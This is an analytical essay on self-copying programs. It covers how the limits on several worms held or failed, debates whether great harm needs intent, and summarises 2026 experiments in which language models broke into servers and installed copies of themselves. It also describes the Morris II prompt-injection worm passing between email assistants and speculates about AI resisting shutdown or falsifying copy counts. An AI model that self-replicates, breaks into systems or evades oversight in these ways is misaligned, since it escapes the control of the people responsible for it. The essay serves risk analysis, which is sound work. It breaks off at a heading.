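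In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security in 2025, Zetter said that other attackers had used some of Stuxnet's tactics since 2010 but had so far refrained from the most dangerous ones, though she had no doubt they could use them. She also said the discovery of Stuxnet had drawn attention to industrial control systems, where researchers then found serious flaws unrelated to it. Energy Central's *What are the unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025) objected that the hearing had concentrated on network security, although Stuxnet had used networks only to reach the controllers and did its damage by altering a physical process.

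## Other released programs whose limits failed or held

The Morris worm and Stuxnet became famous because they spread so far, so they cannot show how often limits on copying fail. Five other programs broaden the comparison, though it is still small. The Xerox PARC research worm and the Welchia worm caused trouble that their makers apparently did not want. Investigators disagree about whether the same is true of NotPetya, which damaged companies around the world in 2017. Flame's operators kept control of its copying, and an outsider slowed WannaCry by registering a web address.

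### The Xerox PARC worm

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network. The researchers wanted to use the many machines that stood idle at night. Each worm consisted of several segments, one per computer, and every segment carried the number of segments the worm should have. If a segment stopped reporting, the others looked for an idle machine and copied the program to it.

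The intended scope is clearer here than in the other cases because the makers described it themselves. A worm was meant to use only a set number of idle machines and not to write to anyone's disk. It could not seize a busy machine, since an Alto had to accept a restart from the network. The researchers also left out disk-access code, and they knew of no case of a worm trying to write to a disk.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. The next morning they found dozens of crashed machines. If somebody restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it crashed each new host before it could join the worm. The worm therefore stayed short of segments and kept looking for more. The size limit was in force all night, but it counted only working segments, not crashed machines.

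Nobody could tell which machines were still spreading the worm, and some were in locked rooms. But the researchers had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop. They stopped every worm by sending a special packet over the network from a separate program. About 100 machines still needed restarting by hand, because a crashed Alto could not respond to the network.

A broken connection could also make a worm grow. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If somebody disconnects the middle, each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement, so there are four segments when the connection returns. Similarly, a worm of *n* segments that splits into *p* isolated parts can grow to *p* × *n*, because each part builds itself back up to *n* segments without detecting the others.

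The researchers made the worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information. They programmed each segment to treat itself as faulty and quit if it kept missing the others' reports. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them. One ran for more than a month.

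Conditions were unusually good for controlling a worm, because one laboratory ran the whole network and its staff knew about the experiments. Even so, an orderly shutdown took planning. If 120 machines finished a test together and all requested their usual program from the same server, the server could not keep up, so the researchers made each machine wait a random time before making its request.

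### Welchia's repairs and its end date

Shoch and Hupp also mention an early program called Creeper, one version of which copied itself around the Arpanet, and another, Reaper, that moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper to shut down. In August 2003, Welchia, also known as Nachi, did something similar on a far larger scale to Blaster, a worm that had begun spreading through a flaw in Windows a week earlier. According to InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Welchia deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and restarted the computer.

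The author's aims have to be inferred from this behaviour. The network equipment maker Cisco noted that Welchia also opened a port for "malicious jobs", so it is not certain that the author meant well. But nothing suggests that the author wanted Welchia to block the networks of the computers it was repairing.

The trouble came from the way Welchia searched for hosts. It first sent each address a ping, a short message used to check whether a computer is there. Slides hosted by NANOG, an association of network operators, list the block of about 65,000 addresses around the infected computer's own among Welchia's targets. Cisco gives the size of each ping as 92 bytes, so a single computer could sweep that block by sending about 6 megabytes, without anyone noticing. If 1,000 infected computers at one company each swept a block once, the company's network would have had to carry 65 million pings,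 or 6 gigabytes.

Cisco reported overloaded processors and lost traffic on its equipment. Symantec reported "severe disruptions" inside large companies and raised its threat rating from level 2 to level 4 the day after the worm appeared. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* shows that sensors elsewhere also recorded the extra traffic. But according to the NANOG slides, some networks suffered much more than others, which would make sense if most pings stayed close to the infected computers.

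One of Welchia's limits seems to have held. Once the host's clock reached 1 January 2004, a copy deleted itself the next time it ran. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the infected computers by that date. He believed the rest lost the worm when they restarted in the new year, and he wrote on 20 January that traffic was back to normal. If he was right, the end date removed between two and four times as many copies as administrators had in four and a half months. This is one operator's estimate, and he didn't explain how he made it.

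Blaster outlasted Welchia, the worm meant to wipe it out. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported that Microsoft's removal tool was finding 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day in December 2005, two years after Welchia had mostly disappeared. Welchia's end date did more than Stuxnet's, which left existing copies in place, but it did not prevent the disruption in August 2003, which began within a day of Welchia's release.

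### NotPetya and the dispute over its spread

On 27 June 2017 a program now known as NotPetya began encrypting computers in Ukraine and demanding a ransom of $300 in bitcoin. The demand was a cover, and the antivirus company ESET (2017) found that its makers had altered the encryption so that even they could not supply a working key. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law, notes that Ukraine, the United States and Britain blamed Russia. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with a series of attacks that included NotPetya.

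The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine use. They had gained access to its update server and hidden a backdoor in three of its updates. NotPetya spread from the first computers across local networks using stolen passwords and EternalBlue, a method of attacking Windows that originated at the US National Security Agency. ESET found that NotPetya used EternalBlue only against local addresses. It reached other countries because companies there had private network links to branches or partners in Ukraine.

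About 80% of affected systems were in Ukraine, according to CCDCOE, and Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* cites a police count of more than 2,000 affected companies there. But the largest published losses were at multinationals. A Wired article by Andy Greenberg, reposted by the Ukrainian security firm ISSP, gives $870 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for FedEx and $250 million to $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) puts the combined losses of a FedEx subsidiary, an American drug manufacturer and a Pennsylvania hospital group at nearly $1 billion. That is less than the $1.27 billion the article gives for Merck and FedEx alone, so even the companies' own figures need some caution.

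ESET concluded that NotPetya's makers had "underestimated" how well it would spread and that it went out of control. ESET's evidence was a second backdoor, on the update server. The backdoor helps explain how NotPetya entered so many Ukrainian companies, but it doesn't show what its makers expected to happen next.

Maschmeyer, writing in the journal International Security, argues more fully that the attackers lost control of NotPetya. He says they could not have mapped in advance how it would spread across hundreds of thousands of computers. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. He notes that the same group's next program, BadRabbit, relied on people installing a fake software update, allowed its encryption to be reversed, and reached only about 200 targets. He interprets these changes as attempts to gain more control.

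Two of Maschmeyer's points are weaker than they look. ESET called a clean M.E.Doc update "an unexpected event for the attackers" when explaining a May attack with a program called XData, but Maschmeyer cites the remark and places the update days before NotPetya. He also dates the start of work on BadRabbit to about September 2016, nine months before NotPetya, so its narrower design may not have been a reaction to NotPetya. The damage in Russia is better evidence, although the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which publishes research on military affairs, says nobody has tried to measure it.

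Others think the attackers knew that NotPetya would hit foreign companies. Craig Williams of Cisco told Greenberg that it was a political message to anyone who did business in Ukraine, and that calling it accidental was "wishful thinking". In Vice's *NotPetya Ushered In a New Era of Malware*, the security researcher Roel Schouwenberg argues that the attackers had been inside the accounting software long enough to know that its users included foreign companies. He sees no sign that they tried to restrict the attack to Ukraine, but admits that any account of their motives is conjecture.

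The backdoor supports Schouwenberg's view to some extent. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found that the backdoor collected the registration number that every organisation doing business in Ukraine must have. The attackers could therefore have identified each company and chosen which ones to hit, though apparently they sent NotPetya to all of them. But a registration number doesn't reveal which foreign networks a company's computers can reach, so the attackers could have known who their first victims were and still misjudged who else NotPetya would infect.

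NotPetya's makers did, however, choose to restrict EternalBlue to local networks, although WannaCry had used it across the open internet six weeks earlier. The restriction may have been an attempt to contain the program, a possibility Schouwenberg does not consider. It may also have been a practical choice, since the M.E.Doc update had already put the program inside the companies they wanted to reach.

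The attackers' indifference would explain most of this evidence. In the indictment, prosecutors accuse the officers of acting "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties", but this is only an accusation, and it covers four years of attacks. The attackers very probably expected some damage to foreign companies and did little to prevent it. We don't know whether they foresaw anything like the eventual scale, so NotPetya is not a clear case of a limit that failed.

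NotPetya is a clearer case of a program that its makers could not recall. The attackers could send commands through the backdoor to computers that ran M.E.Doc, but ESET describes no way to send them to copies that had spread from those computers to other machines. Stopping those copies would not have restored data they had already destroyed. Maersk recovered the records its network depended on only because a power cut had taken one server in Ghana offline before the attack.

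### Flame and WannaCry

Flame was an espionage program for Windows that Kaspersky disclosed in May 2012. It could copy itself over local networks and onto removable drives, but only when its operators switched this on. They could therefore choose where it spread and check the result before going further.

Flame's operators could also remove it. Within days of Kaspersky's announcement, some of Flame's servers sent infected computers a command to delete the program and overwrite the disk space it had used. Symantec saw the command arrive on computers that Symantec had deliberately infected. This is the best example of recall among these programs, but it worked only on computers that still contacted a server the operators controlled, and outsiders don't know how many did. Researchers already had samples of Flame by then, so removing it could not keep it secret.

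WannaCry encrypted files for ransom and spread around the world on 12 May 2017. Each new copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it quit. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it that day, hoping to track infections. He did not know that this would stop new copies from running.

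The makers' reason for including the check is uncertain. They may have wanted an off switch. Hutchins thought it was more likely a crude way to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every web request. The makers had not registered the address, so anyone could, and the check had no exception like the one in Morris's duplicate check.

Registering the address slowed WannaCry, but files it had already encrypted stayed encrypted, and a copy on a network that blocked the address could still run. Within days, other people released altered versions, some of which checked a different address.

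### Comparing the controls

The table sets out the five cases. The entries for intended scope are inferences, except for Xerox PARC.

| Program | Intended scope | Limit or control | What happened | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox PARC worm | A few idle machines in one laboratory | A target number of segments | About 100 machines crashed overnight | The makers' stop packet worked |
| Welchia | Computers open to Blaster, until 2004 | An end date | Its pings disrupted large networks | Copies deleted themselves after the date |
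| NotPetya | Businesses in Ukraine; foreign reach disputed | EternalBlue used only on local networks | Damage in more than 60 countries | No known recall; victims rebuilt their systems |
| Flame | Computers its operators chose | Copying off until ordered | No known uncontrolled outbreak | The operators removed at least some copies |
| WannaCry | Apparently as many computers as possible | A web address check of uncertain purpose | Worldwide spread within hours | An outsider registered the address |

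Of the limits that makers set before release, end dates have the best record, though that record includes only Welchia and Stuxnet. A copy can check an end date using only its host's clock, but to limit the total number of copies, it needs a count of the others. The Xerox worms were designed to share that information, but they lost track when machines crashed or connections broke. Copies of the Morris worm and Stuxnet had no such count. However, an end date limits only how long a worm spreads, and both Welchia and Stuxnet had spread widely before their end dates.

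NotPetya's restriction to local networks has a different weakness. As far as ESET could tell, the restriction worked as written, but private links had joined offices in different countries into what the program treated as one local network, so it could still spread across national borders.

Controls that operators kept after release worked at Xerox PARC and, at least in part, for Flame. They need a channel that reaches the copies and somebody who notices the problem in time, and at Xerox nobody noticed until morning. Other people can also attack or observe such a channel, as happened when Symantec redirected the addresses that Stuxnet's copies reported to. Flame's default was safer because a copy that lost contact with its operators would not receive an order to start spreading.

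How outsiders can stop a program depends on what its makers happened to leave in the code. Hutchins only had to register an address to stop WannaCry from spreading, whereas the people fighting the Morris worm had to block new copies on one machine after another. A maker who wants a program to survive has good reason to remove a weakness like WannaCry's, so defenders can't count on finding one.

### The missing cases

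These comparisons cannot give a failure rate, because people mostly hear about programs that cause trouble. Suppose makers release 100 programs with limits, and ten exceed their intended scope. If outsiders learn of nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the 18 publicly known programs will be failures, although the true rate is one in ten.

Like NotPetya, XData entered through the accounting software M.E.Doc and spread across local networks with stolen passwords, but it stayed mostly in Ukraine. Maschmeyer counts 134 victims. ESET suggests that a clean M.E.Doc update had removed the backdoor from most computers the day before the attackers used it. If so, luck kept the outbreak small. ESET also notes that XData attracted little media attention. Without NotPetya six weeks later, few people outside Ukraine would have had a reason to study it. The oldest known version of Stuxnet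 was also obscure until later versions became famous.

Some failures go unreported too. An intelligence agency that loses control of a program for a few days has no reason to announce it, and researchers may never find a program that hides well. The Irregular Warfare Initiative writes that operational experience suggests the unintended harm from state cyber operations has remained limited. That may be true, but outsiders can judge only from the operations they know about. Shoch and Hupp are unusual in reporting both the night their worm crashed the laboratory's machines and the weeks in which later worms caused no trouble, though they did not say how many worms they had run in all.

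## Do the two cases show that great harm needs no intent?

The Morris worm and Stuxnet seem to support a general argument that a program can do great harm even if nobody wants the harm. If the argument works, people can worry about self-copying AI without first settling whether an AI system has a mind. It has five steps:

1. Neither program had beliefs or goals of its own.
2. Much of the harm was not what the makers aimed at.
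3. That harm came from the number and reach of copies that each followed their instructions.
4. So large harm can arise although neither the program nor its maker intends it.
5. So the danger from self-copying AI need not depend on the AI having a mind or goals.

Premise 1 is the safest. Stuxnet only compared a PLC's settings with fixed values, though it is natural to describe it as hunting for centrifuges. The Morris worm tried its methods of breaking into a machine in a fixed order and could not devise a new one when they all failed. Anyone who says that these programs had goals would probably have to say the same of a thermostat. The other steps, which concern what the makers wanted and knew, are less secure. How much blame the makers deserve is a separate question.

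### A scale from aimed-at to overlooked results

A maker can cause a result without aiming at it in several ways. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished most of them in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He took the case of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot dead during a stag hunt, and varied what Tyrrel wanted and knew.

Bentham calls the king's death directly intentional whether Tyrrel wanted it as an end, out of hatred, or as a means of robbing the body, because in both versions the prospect of the death helped move him to shoot. In another version, Tyrrel aims at a stag, sees that he is just as likely to hit the king, and shoots anyway. Bentham still counts the death as intentional, but only "obliquely", because it is no part of Tyrrel's reason for shooting. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or thought there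 was no danger of it, the death was unintentional.

In the next chapter, Bentham distinguishes ways of overlooking a result. Tyrrel might not know that the king is nearby. Or he might know this but wrongly believe that a bank of earth stands between them and will stop the arrow. In that case he has considered the danger and trusted a safeguard that does not exist.

Bentham's examples include no case between even odds and no perceived danger. Tyrrel would fall between them if he saw a one-in-twenty chance of hitting the king and shot anyway. People who release self-copying programs may often be in this position, so the table adds a level for accepted risk. Its entries for the two worms are inferences from the evidence about their makers' aims.

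| Relation to the result | Tyrrel's shot | Morris worm | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at, as an end or a means | He wants the king dead, or wants to rob him | Spread to many machines | Sabotage at Natanz; infection of the first companies |
| Foreseen as likely | He aims at a stag but is as likely to hit the king | A little computing time used on each host | Infection of some of those companies' business partners |
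| Accepted as a risk | He sees a small chance of hitting the king | A few surplus copies | Perhaps discovery |
| Overlooked because of a trusted safeguard | He thinks a bank will stop the arrow | The overload | No clear example |
| Overlooked altogether | He does not know the king is near | Perhaps the disruption from disconnecting sites | Perhaps the eventual number of infected computers |

### Placing the overload and the wide infection

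Morris relied on his duplicate check and routine shutdowns to limit surplus copies, so his position was close to that of the Tyrrel who trusts the bank of earth. But his own one-in-seven rule weakened the duplicate check, so he must have accepted some surplus copies.

It can be true both that Morris knew the worm could slow machines down and that he had no idea it would disable them, because he foresaw the kind of effect but badly misjudged its size. Premise 2 holds for the overload, mainly because the overload exposed a worm that he had tried hard to hide.

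Stuxnet's wide infection is harder to classify. Its makers infected the first companies to reach Natanz. They could not know which other computer would pass the worm to the right engineer, so any computer in those companies' circle of partners was a possible link. Someone who has lost a cousin's address might write to all 40 people in a town with the cousin's surname. Only one letter reaches the cousin, but the writer sent all 40 as a means of finding him. By the same reasoning, many infections in Iran were a means of reaching Natanz, even though they did not lead there.

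This reasoning does not apply to a computer with no useful connection to the plant. About 40% of the infected hosts that Symantec counted were outside Iran, and most of those infections were probably side effects. A few of the hosts may have belonged to foreign suppliers through whom the worm could have reached the plant.

Philosophers have a similar difficulty with the doctrine of double effect. It says that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when they may not cause it as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the "problem of closeness", which arises when a harm is so close to the means a person chooses that it is hard to say whether the person intends it or merely foresees it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to draw the line, but none has clearly succeeded. Premise 2 is therefore true of a large minority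 of Stuxnet's infections and debatable for the rest.

People are also more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, according to research by Joshua Knobe cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A critic and a supporter of the operation could therefore agree about everything the makers knew and still disagree about whether the makers "intended" to infect a steel company. Asking what the makers did is safer. They released the worm at more companies in May 2010, after it had begun to spread from one company to another.

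The step to premise 4 also has a weakness, because it moves from what the makers aimed at (premise 2) to what they intended. Bentham called a result "obliquely intentional" if someone foresaw it as likely but did not aim at it. If Stuxnet's makers expected the worm to infect other companies, they obliquely intended those infections. The case would then show only that a worm can have large effects that nobody aimed at.

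The Morris worm's overload in 1988 and the night of crashes at Xerox PARC both support the stronger claim that harm can arise when the maker neither wants nor expects it. The argument therefore depends much more on the Morris worm than on Stuxnet.

### Merton on unanticipated consequences

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published a paper on why people fail to foresee the results of what they do. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* discusses five reasons: ignorance, error, an overriding interest in the immediate result, basic values that rule out thinking about consequences, and public predictions that fail because they change people's behaviour.

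Ignorance and error explain most of what went wrong in 1988. Morris didn't know how many computers his worm could enter. Merton writes that error can enter when people assess a situation, predict how it will develop, choose a course of action or carry it out. Morris erred in at least two of these ways, by predicting far too few repeat infections and by making several programming errors.

Merton's third source, which he calls the "imperious immediacy of interest", may fit Stuxnet better. People can want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else their action will do. This would explain why Obama got only hedged answers when he asked about damage outside the plant. But the makers may instead have considered the wider spread carefully and accepted it. Outsiders can't tell which without a record of the makers' discussions.

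Merton adds that unforeseen consequences are not always unwelcome. Stuxnet's makers, for instance, are unlikely to have planned the closer scrutiny of industrial control systems that followed its discovery. He also warns that people redescribe their purposes after the event. His example is a thrown rider who claims he was simply dismounting. Makers of a worm that causes trouble have the opposite temptation, to claim they never meant a result they had accepted.

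None of Merton's five sources of unintended results is specific to software. His paper supports premise 2 because it suggests that unintended results are an ordinary part of human planning. For the same reason, it does not support premise 3, that copying was responsible.

### What is left for copying to explain

Copying was one of several causes of the harm. The makers of both programs deliberately built them to enter other people's computers without permission. Shared flaws in widely used software let one attack work on thousands of machines, and defenders added to the disruption in 1988 by disconnecting their sites. We can roughly judge how much each factor mattered by imagining the case without it.

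| Factor removed | Morris worm | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | One program guesses passwords on one machine | Sabotage is still possible if somebody carries the program in; few other computers are infected |
| Entry without permission | The worm runs only where owners agree, but could still overload those machines | No covert attack |
| Software flaws | Slower spread, through trusted logins and guessed passwords | Slower spread, partly through shared folders |
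| Disconnection by defenders | Less disruption to mail, but probably more infections | Little change |

This comparison shows that Stuxnet's most serious harm does not support the argument, because the makers intended to damage the centrifuges and the payload did so. Copying may have carried the payload into the plant, but the damage does not show that copying alone is dangerous. Only the infections elsewhere fit premises 2 and 3, and the known harm from those was mostly the effort needed to clean the infected computers.

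The 1988 Morris worm, by contrast, would have done almost no harm if it had not copied itself. It had to break into machines to spread as it did, but break-ins were probably not necessary for copying to get out of control, since the Xerox PARC worm crashed dozens of machines without using any security flaw.

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, illustrates the underlying problem with a chatbot that advises someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person who follows the advice has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies give it to a million people, the park becomes overcrowded. Nobody could find a mistake by examining any single copy. Critch and Russell conclude that an AI system needs "scope sensitivity", meaning that it should adjust its behavior to the number of copies running, usually by being more cautious. Each copy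 therefore needs at least a rough estimate of that number.

Password guessing by one copy of the Morris worm did little harm by itself, but dozens of copies made a machine unusable. Some of the worm's code was faulty, but even the parts that worked as written became harmful when many copies ran at once.

Programs that don't copy themselves can also cause harm that nobody intended. In a fictional story from *TASRA*, a company tests an advice bot for six months and finds that almost none of its users regret using it. The company then offers it as a free download, and more than half of all people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. Whole groups of friends receive this advice at once, encourage one another, and leave their jobs or colleges. The trial missed this effect because it had not recruited groups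 of friends, much as a test of Morris's worm on five machines could have missed what happened on fifty.

Critch and Russell also give a real example, the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the American stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes. People later reversed the damage. These programs did not copy themselves or break into anything, and the companies running them had not planned a crash together.

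Self-copying is therefore one of several ways that many programs acting at once can cause harm. With self-copying, though, the number of copies grows without anybody deciding to add another, and nobody has a list of where they are. The company in the story could at least stop offering downloads, while Morris had no comparable step to take once his worm was loose. Premise 3 is correct that copying played a large role in the 1988 case, provided it does not imply that copying was enough by itself.

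### Whether either case was a catastrophe

Premise 4 is about large harm, and an outage across a national network was large by the standards of 1988. It was far from a catastrophe as researchers on AI risk use the word. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as more than one million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence, or economic losses of at least $100 billion. The highest estimate for the Morris worm, $96 million, is less than a thousandth of that amount and would still be far below it after adjusting for inflation since 1988.

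NotPetya did much more damage, but the losses Greenberg reported for Merck, FedEx and Maersk total roughly $1.5 billion, about one sixty-fifth of the threshold. NotPetya is also a poor example of harm without intent, because its makers meant to destroy data.

The duration of harm matters as well as its size. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe a classification by Stix and colleagues that sorts losses of control over AI by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly, and persistence is how hard the consequences are to interrupt. An event low on both is a "deviation", one with high severity and low persistence is "bounded" loss of control, and one high on both is "strict" loss of control.

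By this measure, the 1988 outage looks like a deviation, since most machines were back on the network within a week. Stuxnet fits none of the three categories. It could install itself on new computers for three years, which suggests fairly high persistence, but it is only known to have physically damaged its target.

A defender of the argument can reply that the two cases show a mechanism for harm but don't show how large the harm could get. The damage also depends on what relies on the infected computers. In 1988 the internet had roughly 60,000 computers, and few essential services depended on it. By 2017 a program that spread between computers could stop work at hospitals, a drug maker and a shipping line. Recovery in 1988 was also unusually easy, because the worm damaged no files and restarting a machine removed it.

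This is a good reply to anyone who takes the modest harm of 1988 as proof that such harm will always be modest, but it does not show how large the harm could become. The overload in 1988 also limited the worm, because it exposed the worm within hours and slowed the machines that were spreading it. Stuxnet lasted longer partly because it left most of its hosts undisturbed. If these cases are typical, a worm that does harm by accident tends to be either disruptive and quickly noticed or quiet and fairly harmless. A hidden fault that affected every copy at once would be an exception, but neither worm had one.

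### From worms to self-copying AI

Premise 5 is only that the danger "need not" depend on a mind or goals. One example is enough to support that claim, and the 1988 overload is a fairly good one. An AI system that copied itself could have a similar fault. But we can't infer from one example how likely such harm is to happen again, on a larger scale, with a different technology.

Nobody could derive probabilities for AI risks from the history of two worms, or use that history to check them. At present, these probabilities come largely from expert judgment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years.

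Premise 5 also combines two claims that should be separated. Many people who fear powerful AI already agree that the danger does not require a mind with feelings. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it is a mistake to ask whether AI will hate humanity, because a system might acquire resources or keep itself running just to help it complete a task. The paper draws on a 2022 work by Carlsmith, whose argument concerns highly capable systems that pursue objectives in conflict with human interests. The paper adds that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power. On this view, the danger comes mainly from a system's goals and does not require hostility.

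In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the best case that goals matter. They argue that developers do not know how to specify a goal without leaving loopholes. A system that pursues an imperfect goal may then find that avoiding shutdown and gaining power help it succeed, whatever the goal is. If the system is also better than people at planning, persuasion and programming, people may be unable to regain control. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk's severity as extreme and its likelihood as unknown.

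Uuk and colleagues also focus on systems that seek power. They reason that it is much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable, although they accept that people could lose control of either kind.

The history of worms gives this position some support. Simple defences, such as renaming the compiler in 1988 or registering WannaCry's web address, worked because the copies could not respond to them. Defenders would have lost this advantage against a program that could recognise such an obstacle and search for a way round it. The lack of goal-directed adaptation that premise 1 describes was a large part of what limited the harm.

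Critch and Russell make the best case for the other side. They accept that a single AI system with the wrong goals is a serious danger, but argue that the combined behaviour of many systems can also harm societies, even when nobody in particular is responsible. In one of their stories, automated companies trade mainly with one another and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. People depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. No company sets out to harm anyone, but each pursues profit and growth, so the story shows how a catastrophe might happen without a harmful goal, but not without any goals at all.

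Copying might also produce adaptation that nobody planned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that autonomous replication could lead to AI systems "optimized for survival and spread rather than human values". Selection is one way this could happen. If copies differ slightly, and the ones that are harder to remove leave more copies, later generations will be harder to remove even if no copy has survival as a goal. The two worms don't provide a test of this idea, because their copies did not develop useful variations of their own.

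For AI, the choice between faulty copying and dangerous goals may be too simple. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI models copied themselves because a prompt told them to, and chose their own methods for getting into each server. Such a system has a goal in the limited sense that it works towards an assigned task. If the person who released it made a mistake like Morris's, it could produce far too many copies, and those copies might also find ways round the defenders' repairs. The maker would not have intended this, and the AI would not need any aim beyond its task. This is probably a more serious danger than a repeat of 1988, but it involves goals, which premise 5 was meant to leave out.

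The two positions also lead to different precautions. Bengio and colleagues propose an AI system that has no goals of its own and can estimate the harm of another system's proposed action before allowing it. This guardrail might approve an action that is harmless for one copy if it had no information that 10,000 others were about to do the same. Critch and Russell want each copy to account for the number of other copies, which would help with that problem but would not restrain a system that had a reason to falsify the count.

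## What experiments with self-copying AI show about limits

In 2026, three research groups published experiments in which AI models spread a working AI program from one computer to another. The researchers told the models to do this and controlled all the computers, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI system would start copying itself unprompted. They are better evidence about what happens to limits when the program they are meant to restrict can also write code.

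### Three things called AI worms

The term "AI worm" can mean text that makes AI assistants pass it on, malware that queries a language model, or a model that copies itself.

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a self-spreading text and called it Morris II, after the 1988 worm. It moved between AI assistants that read and write email. An assistant stored an incoming message, looked it up later while drafting a reply, and repeated the message's instructions in that reply, which then reached somebody else's assistant. The text can't run by itself, so it is closer to what Spafford called a virus. A 2026 study by Nassi and others, cited in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), groups such texts under the name "promptware", meaning attacks that use a hijacked assistant's tools and memory as stages of a longer break-in. Whoever runs the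 assistants can still intervene, because the text needs their software to spread.

An ordinary malware program can get its next step from a language model. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, describes a prototype by the security company Dreadnode that uses a model already installed on the computer it attacks. Malware often receives commands from a server, as Stuxnet could, which defenders can block. Dreadnode's prototype doesn't need a server, but it works only on computers that have a suitable model.

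A model copies itself by transferring its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to another computer and starting the copy there. It must be able to read those parameters, which is possible if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. This is the closest of the three to Spafford's definition of a worm, because the copy is complete and runs by itself.

Some designs fall between these categories. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *personality self replicators* considers agents that copy their instructions but rely on a leading company's model. Such an agent could change models almost as easily as it changes its instructions, so it might keep running if one company cut it off. Guan and colleagues' worm also combines approaches. It installs a model on computers with a powerful graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. On other computers,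 it installs only its control program, which sends questions to a model elsewhere.

### From separate steps to a full copying cycle

To copy itself, a model has to get into another computer, move its parameters there, install the software that runs them and start the copy. Researchers at first tested these steps separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of such tasks, and found that they could not yet do every part. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. In 2025, another group got a model to copy itself in 70% of attempts, but had given it direct access to the target.

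In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying together. They gave each model one prompt and no further help. The model had to break into a server through a faulty web application, find login details there, and install an open-weight model along with the software that lets it issue commands. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Each application was easy to attack, with a single planted flaw and no defences behind it.

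The table shows results for the first target. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates, so the last column gives the success rate for all runs.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
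| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their makers keep the parameters private, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert who considers the rise in the success rate of Anthropic's models, from 6% to 81%, the new finding. Those models became much better at breaking in and installing software, but no Claude model copied itself in these tests.

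Breaking in was usually the easier part of self-copying. In the runs it didn't refuse, Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target 64% of the time, but the helper process it started found the model's files only 26% of the time. The Morris worm had no comparable difficulty because it copied only a few small files.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on one of them. It broke into the next machine and installed a copy of itself. Each new copy did the same, using a different flaw each time, until all four machines had a copy. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had made each copy's next target reachable under the same name, so no copy had to search for its target.

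A single successful chain doesn't show that such a worm would keep spreading. If each copy makes one attempt and succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did against the first target, about one chain in 27 will get through three steps. The number of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one working copy on average. At that success rate, each would have to attack more than three machines, or keep retrying the ones it had failed to infect.

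### A week on a vulnerable network

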